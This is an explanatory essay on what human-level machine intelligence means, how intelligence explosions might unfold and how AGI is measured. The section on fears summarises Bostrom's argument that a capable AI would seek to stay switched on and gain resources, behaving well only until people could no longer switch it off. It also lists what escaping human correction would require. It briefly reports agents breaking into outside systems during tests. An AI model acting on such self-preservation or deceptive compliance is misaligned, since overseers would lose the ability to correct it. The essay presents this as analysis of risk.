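# Human-level machine intelligence: why it is feared and what it would require beyond problem-solving

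## What human-level machine intelligence means

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, including following an argument, learning a trade, writing a program, and noticing that a plan has gone wrong and thinking of another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common name for roughly the same thing, and it emphasizes breadth. A chess program that beats every living player but can do nothing else is not AGI. Superintelligence would exceed human level. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes one definition of it from an earlier survey, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

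People use these words so loosely that one expert can call a machine AGI while another thinks it is nowhere near. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Musser replied that month in a Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that machines met some older definitions years ago but still lack faculties that are essential under others.

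### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would set off an unstoppable arms race. His definition required a machine to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, credits Gubrud with the first use but quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a theory about the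 mind than it was.

The term did not spread from there. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad, human-level abilities. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls emailing friends for ideas in "2002 or so" (Burnell and colleagues say 2001). Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and is now a co-author of the DeepMind paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud. The name echoes the "general intelligence" of psychology, the g factor that IQ tests try to measure. Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI" because philosophers already used that term for a claim about machines having minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too disparaging for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue.

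Goertzel and Pennachin's book described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that solves complex problems in many contexts and, above all, learns to solve problems nobody had told it about when it was made. A machine built with every existing skill that never learned another could pass Gubrud's test of replacing a worker, but it would not meet the book's definition.

Survey researchers needed a definition of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that respondents could put a date on, and they chose an economic one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition used by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being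 human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The H in that definition stands for "high-level". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for "human-level". Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* also uses "high-level" but sets a much lower bar, requiring only a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A forecast of "HLMI" by some year therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

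### How a current system is made and run

Nearly every current candidate for AGI is a large language model (LLM) with other software around it. The model is a network of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Engineers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and run it through the network passage by passage. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that does. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the right token. If the passage reads "the capital of France is Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This stage,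 called pre-training, repeats these steps over trillions of tokens. Many models train on images and sound as well as text during this stage.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks predicting the next word is a special skill, although it sounds as narrow as playing chess. In his view, doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that has both can attempt an open-ended range of requests.

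After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times and a checker scores each attempt. The checker can be a set of tests for a computer program, the known answer for a sum, or, for an essay, the preference of a reader or of another model that imitates readers. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that led to the better attempts. Developers do not have to show the model how to solve a problem as long as the checker can recognise a solution. RL is therefore easiest to apply where solutions are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

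A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model generates text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. Beyond its weights, it can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can process at once. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", from what the window currently holds. In-context learning is lost when the session ends, unless a program has saved it.

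Current models also write out long stretches of working before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it, drop it and start again. Users can adjust the amount of computation used at this stage, which is called inference compute. With the same weights, a model will often solve a harder problem if the user pays for more tokens, or for several attempts from which to pick the best.

The model needs tools to act on anything outside the text. It writes a request in an agreed format, perhaps to search the web or run code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. A model that repeats this loop to pursue a goal is an agent, and the software that runs the loop is the harness. The harness also selects what to keep when the window fills up, stores notes in files, and retries failed steps. Systems with the same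 weights but different harnesses can therefore have quite different abilities.

### Which human, which tasks, under what conditions

Whether a machine counts as "human-level" depends on which humans it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system above the sample's median on every ability could match at least half of these people, and one at the 99th percentile on every ability could match almost anyone among them. Even the second result would not show how the system compares with experts, because a sample of the general public would include few specialists such as surgeons or topologists. Burnell and colleagues also concede that no practical sample captures everything people can do. The AI Impacts definition is stricter, requiring a machine to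 outperform the people who do each task for a living, on every task. No human has ever met that standard, since someone who excels at one profession, such as surgery, does not also excel at all the others.

In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and available tools, and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. This criticism is fair to the many claims that don't specify a sample of people for comparison, but too harsh on those that do, because specifying the sample makes the comparison testable.

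The choice of tasks matters as much. Burnell and colleagues consider only ten cognitive abilities. Grace and colleagues cover everything a worker does, and the tasks in their survey include installing the electrical wiring in a new home. They also asked some respondents when machines could take over every *occupation*. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For the newest round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Their guesses include that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or that they start to consider what employers would adopt rather than what machines could do. The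 respondents asked about occupations had also just answered questions about four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through real cases may have made them more cautious. If even part of the gap comes from wording, AI researchers have no settled idea of what "everything people do" covers.

Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on how long it may take, what tools it may use and how much it may cost. The AI Impacts definition includes "more cheaply", so a machine that equalled every worker at ten times the wage would not meet it. Burnell and colleagues compare a system that fixes a software bug in one minute with one that needs six hours. A test that records only whether the bug is fixed would give both the same score. Tools are harder to account for. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching once the system can go online.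 Burnell and colleagues write that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and the parts may not separate cleanly, and they want the human participants to have the same tools.

People could agree about everything GPT-6 Astra does and still disagree about whether it has human-level intelligence, because they define the term differently. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. If speed counts, as it does under a deadline, then Astra has surpassed him, at least on the work he gives it. Most adults could not do that work at any speed, so Astra is well above the median person on those tasks even if it only equals Goertzel. It would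 fail a test that included physical work such as wiring a house, because a language model on its own has no hands. Agüera y Arcas requires only generality, at any level of performance, and by his standard the far weaker language models of 2023 had already passed. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

Majumdar writes a complete claim that a system has AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the set of tasks that count, μ is the distribution of how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tool calls. He argues that a claim missing any of these is undefined, which is worse than false. He also proves that a very small change in μ can make a system lose its AGI status if the change introduces tasks on which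 its performance collapses. The proof does not show how common such tasks are for real systems.

### The jagged profile

These ambiguities cause few problems when we assess people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does better than average on the others. Psychologists meant this pattern when they spoke of general intelligence. It allows us to make a fair guess from a few test results about a person's other abilities.

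The guess is much less safe for machines, which can be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, since it far exceeds people at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Language models are far broader but still uneven, partly because of how engineers build them. Burnell and colleagues connect the trouble that models have had with spelling to tokens, because a model receives a word as one or two ready-made units rather than as letters. Models' strength in mathematics and code probably comes partly from how easily answers can be checked. Because their weights are fixed, models are worse than a human employee at learning a job over several months.

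When a machine's abilities are jagged, whether it reaches human level depends on how that level is measured. Suppose a person scores 0.7 out of 1 on each of a hundred equally common tasks, and a machine scores 1.0 on eighty of them and 0.2 on the other twenty. The machine's average is 0.84, which is above human level. But the highest score each can be relied on to reach in at least 95 of the hundred tasks is 0.7 for the person and 0.2 for the machine. Majumdar defines both measures, the average and the dependable minimum, and the mathematics doesn't favour either. An employer who can give the twenty bad tasks to somebody else will care about the average, while one who wants to leave the machine alone with the whole job will care about the minimum.

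A machine with uneven abilities therefore reaches the human level in each one at a different time, and these times may be years apart. If matching people at one ability were enough, calculators would count as human-level. But if a machine has to match people at every ability, the first to qualify will be far beyond any person at most of them. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Gubrud had a similar view in 1997, when he expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

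## Why reaching human level is feared

Reaching human level is alarming because people can design AI systems, even though human level may be an arbitrary point on the scale of machine ability. A machine as good as its designers could help to build its successor, and a better one could build it without them. Much of the fear of HLMI is about what happens when that successor is an even better designer.

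### The argument from Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that a machine able to learn from experience would soon outstrip people, because machines do not die and could sharpen one another's wits. He thought they would eventually take control.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was more hopeful about this than most of those who now cite him. His paper opens with the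 claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about what happens if that proviso fails. Bostrom argued that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not have any goal that people value. Staying switched on, keeping the same goal and gaining resources would usually help it achieve whatever goal it had. A machine that understood this would have a reason to behave well while people could switch it off, and to stop once they could not.

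The combined argument begins with a machine that matches people at designing AI. Such a machine must be able to write programs, solve unfamiliar problems, plan experiments and interpret the results, but it does not need unrelated skills such as wiring a house. A machine with uneven abilities could therefore reach this point well before it qualified as HLMI under the stricter definitions, or well after if it was weak at research.

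The fear is that a human-level machine would then design something better than itself, which requires originality. A machine that has absorbed every published paper may be able to reproduce the best existing design. To improve on it, the machine needs an idea that is in none of the papers and a sense, which researchers call "taste", of which ideas deserve a month of expensive computing. A machine without either could take over all the routine work of a laboratory, but progress would still depend on how quickly people had good ideas.

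For the cycle to repeat, the successor has to be better at AI research in particular. It also has to learn from experiments that nobody had run when its training ended, and keep finding ideas after the easy ones run out.

The last step, in which people lose the power to correct the machine, requires different abilities. The machine would have to plan over long periods, predict what people will notice, and persuade them or get around their security. Eventually it would need a way to act in the physical world, because chips and power stations need maintenance. It would also need a goal that conflicts with ours. The cycle of improvement does not require such a conflict, so people who agree about the intelligence explosion can still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

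### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because improvements can become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. People usually call this cycle recursive self-improvement, but they use the term so differently that the paper avoids it as a technical term. Two of the same researchers explain in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that some people count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve the term for a process that runs with no human help.

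Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced the question to a single number in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all research on AI software and that the stock of computers stays the same. In their simplest example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out even though the workforce keeps growing.

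Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and with the same ratio the next doubling takes a little over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty. The doubling times keep shrinking and add up to eight months, so in theory the software improves without limit within that time.

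The general version uses r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If W is that total and S is the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers, then S grows in proportion to W^r. The time between doublings follows from this:

1. For S to double, W has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
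3. The software doing the research is now twice as productive, which halves the time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

At r = 1 this factor is 1, and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2 it is about 0.89. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take roughly 27, 24 and 21, and the infinite series of doublings takes about nine months in total. At r = 0.8 the factor is about 1.19, so after the same 30-day start the next three doublings take about 36, 42 and 50 days. That counts as a fizzle, but the software still improves 64-fold in the first ten months, so a lot can happen before the slowdown matters even when r is below 1.

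Eth and Davidson thought r was probably above 1. From several studies, they estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, which seemed faster than the growth in research effort behind it. That estimate comes from human research and may not hold once machines do the work. They also expected a jump when research became fully automated. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. The jump would be much smaller if the first automated researchers worked slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

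The infinite speed at the end of the series is less believable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. In the nine-month example, the last doublings would have to take seconds, and nobody can train and test a new model that quickly. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, which could still be too fast for people to keep up with.

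### Computing power, experiments and bottlenecks

The formula treats research as if it consisted only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that a few thousand people use now, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Training each new generation of models also takes months.

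Eth and Davidson accept that these limits would slow progress but doubt that they would stop it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the research could ease its own limits. Whether it would do so fast enough depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A very good researcher may get as much from ten well-chosen experiments as a mediocre one gets from a thousand, or there may be no substitute for running the thousand. Cunningham and colleagues know of only one attempt to measure this, which used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, and they report that it was inconclusive. A later Forethought model, presented by Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, includes unknowns besides r, such as how far software is from its physical limits and how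 much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think it is likely. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures, which are expensive to test. An AI that is very good at tuning but poor at new designs would produce a spurt.

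The gains might also be limited to a narrow range of abilities. AI research, programming and parts of mathematics could accelerate, while machines improved no faster at work where success is harder to judge. The machines would then be very strong in some areas but still fall short of HLMI.

The self-improvement loop need not take off at human level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. In this model, the number can pass 1 at any level of ability. An explosion could begin while people were still doing some of the research, and fully automating research would not guarantee one.

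### How much AI research AI does

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading figures in the industry believe machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution. The companies' figures do show AI taking on much more of the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. In September 2026 Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and no outsider has repeated the ratings. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

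These figures describe who does the work and what it costs, but not how much faster AI is improving as a result. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks the company's models were improving eight times as fast. Technical staff give lower numbers when surveyed about how much more productive AI makes them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of 1.4 to 2 times from a METR survey and about 4 times from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. People are poor judges of their own speed, so the rise in these estimates over time is probably more informative than any single one.

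METR has also run a more direct test, which The Decoder describes, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easy improvements, but an AI in a self-improving loop would soon run out of easy improvements too.

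Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether all this help is enough to keep the loop going. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

| Quantity | Rough value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort | 1 | Both roughly triple each year |
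| Rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index | 9% | Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up |
| Points gained on the index for a given proportional rise in efficiency | 6.5 | Past relation between computing power and ability |

The product is about 0.6. On these numbers, AI is helping to improve AI, but not enough for each round of help to set off a bigger one. Each point on the index seems to raise research productivity by 9% at present, and it would have to raise it by about 15% for that to happen.

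I would not put much weight on the exact gap. They themselves call the calculation rough and say that the 9% has been rising.

 

The first row of the table is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is yielding less. In their note for METR, the two authors write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

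### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think the idea of a dangerous threshold is mistaken. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which nobody could doubt had gone off and which changed world politics at once. They expect experts to disagree about whether a given system qualifies as AGI, and businesses to need years to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, because the knowledge needed to make AI models spreads quickly.

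They answer that the fear of losing control confuses capability with power. What a system can do to the world depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities, and people design the surroundings. A brilliant program that cannot send a message or spend money has little power. On this view, no level of intelligence makes control impossible, because people can keep deciding what access each system gets.

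They are right that a company's announcement of AGI would settle very little, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* partly supports their view, since the tipping point it describes is not tied to any level of ability. But their argument about slow adoption is a weaker objection to the self-improvement loop than to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, because the loop can run inside a few companies that already use their own models every day. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI research can accelerate even if the wider economy hardly changes.

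Capability and power are distinct, but automating research makes them harder to separate. A company that wants AI to run its experiments has to give it computers, access to code and permission to act, and it loses much of the benefit if people check every step. Competition gives each company a reason to hand over more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, and that securing and monitoring these systems would then matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that handing over more is still a choice. The disagreement is about whether people would keep choosing caution when it meant losing their lead, and whether they would notice in time if they had stopped.

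Some people who never expected a sudden explosion are now worried too. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is a judgement and does not establish how strong the feedback is. AI can also cause serious harm before it reaches human level. During 2026, AI agents with obvious gaps in their abilities broke into outside organisations' computer systems while being tested by their developers.

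## The abilities a human-level machine would need

We need a list of what a human-level machine should be able to do before we can say which abilities a machine still lacks. Researchers have drawn up several lists that differ in substance, and the choice of list determines what testers measure and how much each ability counts.

### How researchers drew up the lists

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes the outcome of an October 2009 meeting at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, where AI researchers met to plan a route to AGI. The twelve authors, who include Goertzel and Bach, took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field who wanted a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. They drew on child psychology for the stages along the way. Jean Piaget had described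 how a child progresses from grasping and crawling to reasoning about hypothetical events, and Lev Vygotsky had described how children learn from other people and from inherited tools such as books.

Adams and colleagues then listed 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving and acting), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. They admitted that the list was intuitive, because cognitive science could not yet supply a complete one. They wanted it to be broad so that researchers would not pick only the tasks that suited their own test environment. They left the abilities unordered because some research groups began with vision and movement and others with language and logic.

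McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, written just before large language models changed expectations, has a shorter list of seven capabilities: sensory perception, fine motor skills, natural language understanding, problem solving, navigation, creativity, and social and emotional engagement. McKinsey doesn't say how it chose them, and many of its examples come from robotics, such as taking a set of keys out of a pocket. It thought that machine translation had no grasp of context over several sentences, and that no known system had the common sense to deal with a blown light bulb. Language models have since made the first judgement, and much of the second, out of date. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for reading comprehension and commonsense knowledge.

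Hendrycks and colleagues based their own list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which now underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many short tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as working memory, that includes narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and defined AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They left out physical skill because they wanted to measure only the mind.

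This list has far more evidence behind it than the other two, but the evidence is about how people differ from one another. An ability that almost every adult has to the same degree hardly shows up in such data, however important it is. A machine's abilities also don't have to divide along the same lines as a person's.

Google DeepMind's list draws on a wider range of research, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, including awareness of its mistakes. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or suppressing a habit. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition,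 combine the others. The list covers only what a system can do, so a machine may use methods that no brain uses.

### Where navigation and creativity sit

Two abilities move around a good deal from list to list.

| List | Navigation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Part of actuation, next to physical skills and tool use | Part of building and creation, as forming new concepts and verbal invention |
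| McKinsey | One of the seven capabilities | One of the seven capabilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Part of visual working memory | Producing ideas, as part of retrieval fluency |
| Burnell and colleagues | No entry of its own; spatial skills appear under perception, memory and problem solving | Outside the list; related skills appear under executive functions and problem solving |

Researchers classify navigation differently depending on what they take it to be. Adams and colleagues count it as a physical ability. A sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues asks whether the refrigerator is to your left or right when you face the kitchen window. Answering it requires keeping a layout in mind, which is only part of finding your way across an unfamiliar town. Their scoring makes navigation one of four skills that share 4 points out of 100, so a machine that couldn't navigate at all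 would lose very little of its score.

Burnell and colleagues divide navigation into separate abilities. They class locating an object in a scene as perception, remembering where things were as memory, and working out how things could move as problem solving. This makes it easier to see which ability has failed. But a system could pass a test of each ability and still get lost, because navigating requires using them together and continuously.

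Hendrycks and colleagues test creativity by asking for as many uses of a pencil as possible. This measures how quickly one can produce ideas from what one already knows, a skill that shares 6 points with others such as naming objects. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 4 of the 6. A long list of uses would do well on this test even if all of them were already familiar.

Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and measure it objectively. Psychologists commonly say that a creative product must be both new and good, but judgements of what is good are subjective and vary from field to field, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Producing new and good things is also arguably what intelligent behaviour looks like in general. They do include some components of creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, and they put the ability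 to generate new scientific hypotheses and experiments under problem solving.

This ability is hard to measure, which is a reason to leave it unscored but not to consider it unimportant. The argument that AI could improve itself depends on machines having research ideas that nobody has had. On this list, a good overall result for problem solving could hide a weakness in that ability. By contrast, Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call a system human-level if it "could not create new concepts when the situation called for it".

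### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities up to 10 points and add them up, so that 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
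| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each score is the sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning includes full marks for deduction (2), understanding what other people believe (2) and planning (1), half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern (2 out of 4), and nothing for adaptation. In the adaptation test, people sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each card went in the right place. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage because it did not keep what it learned in one session for the next.

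Adding the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term storage would get 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of amnesia would badly impair such a machine, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

A geometric mean is much less forgiving. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5, with each score as a fraction of 10, this gives:

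(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other nine scores are. If the long-term storage score rose from 0 to 3 points, the total would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between these two ways of scoring. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

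M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

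The 24% is less exact than it looks. Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of a full score to keep the formula from breaking down, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% instead of zero. A billionth would have worked equally well and made the mean about 8%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This is weak support for the 24%, because percentages on different scales can easily agree by chance.

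It isn't obvious that a missing ability should count so heavily. Someone deaf from birth might score zero on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. People often work around a missing ability, and engineers build similar workarounds into machines. They make up for poor long-term memory by putting whole collections of documents in the context window, and for unreliable recall by letting the model search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness without fixing it. They expect long context windows to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Whether they are right has to be settled task by task, not by a formula for averaging scores.

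Strict averages also depend more on how finely the list divides each ability. When Fourati applied a geometric mean to the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score fell from 70% to 19% because of its zero for adaptation. A machine that could not find its way would score zero overall if navigation had its own line, but navigation is counted as part of working memory, so nobody looking at the ten scores would notice the failure.

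These scores describe models that are at least a year old. Fourati tried the method on four other models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using 17 existing benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, and again found uneven profiles. The zero for adaptation is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to discover unstated rules by trial and error.

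### Comparing machines with people

Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system by hand, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter three-step procedure, based on their comparison with a representative sample of adults.

1. Testers give the system many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private, or "held out", because a model that met the answers in training may only be remembering them. An independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
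2. The adults do the same tasks under the same conditions, down to the instructions and answer format.
3. For each of the ten faculties, testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats, and they report the ten percentages as a profile.

The human results help interpret the machine's scores. If people average 95% on an easy perception test, a system that scores 80% is weak at it, while a score of 30% on a hard mathematics test may be higher than nearly everyone's. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and several formats for each ability, because the format can raise or lower a score. They also ask for a margin of uncertainty around each result, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and a badly designed task may measure something other than the intended ability.

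So far the procedure is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for four of their ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Social understanding

Three of the 14 areas that Adams and colleagues listed are largely social, and McKinsey thought a machine capable of empathy was a distant prospect. Hendrycks and colleagues include social skills under other abilities. For instance, they count working out what someone else believes as part of reasoning, and recognising emotions in faces as part of vision. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty. They include persuasion in it and note that persuasion could be a harmful capability.

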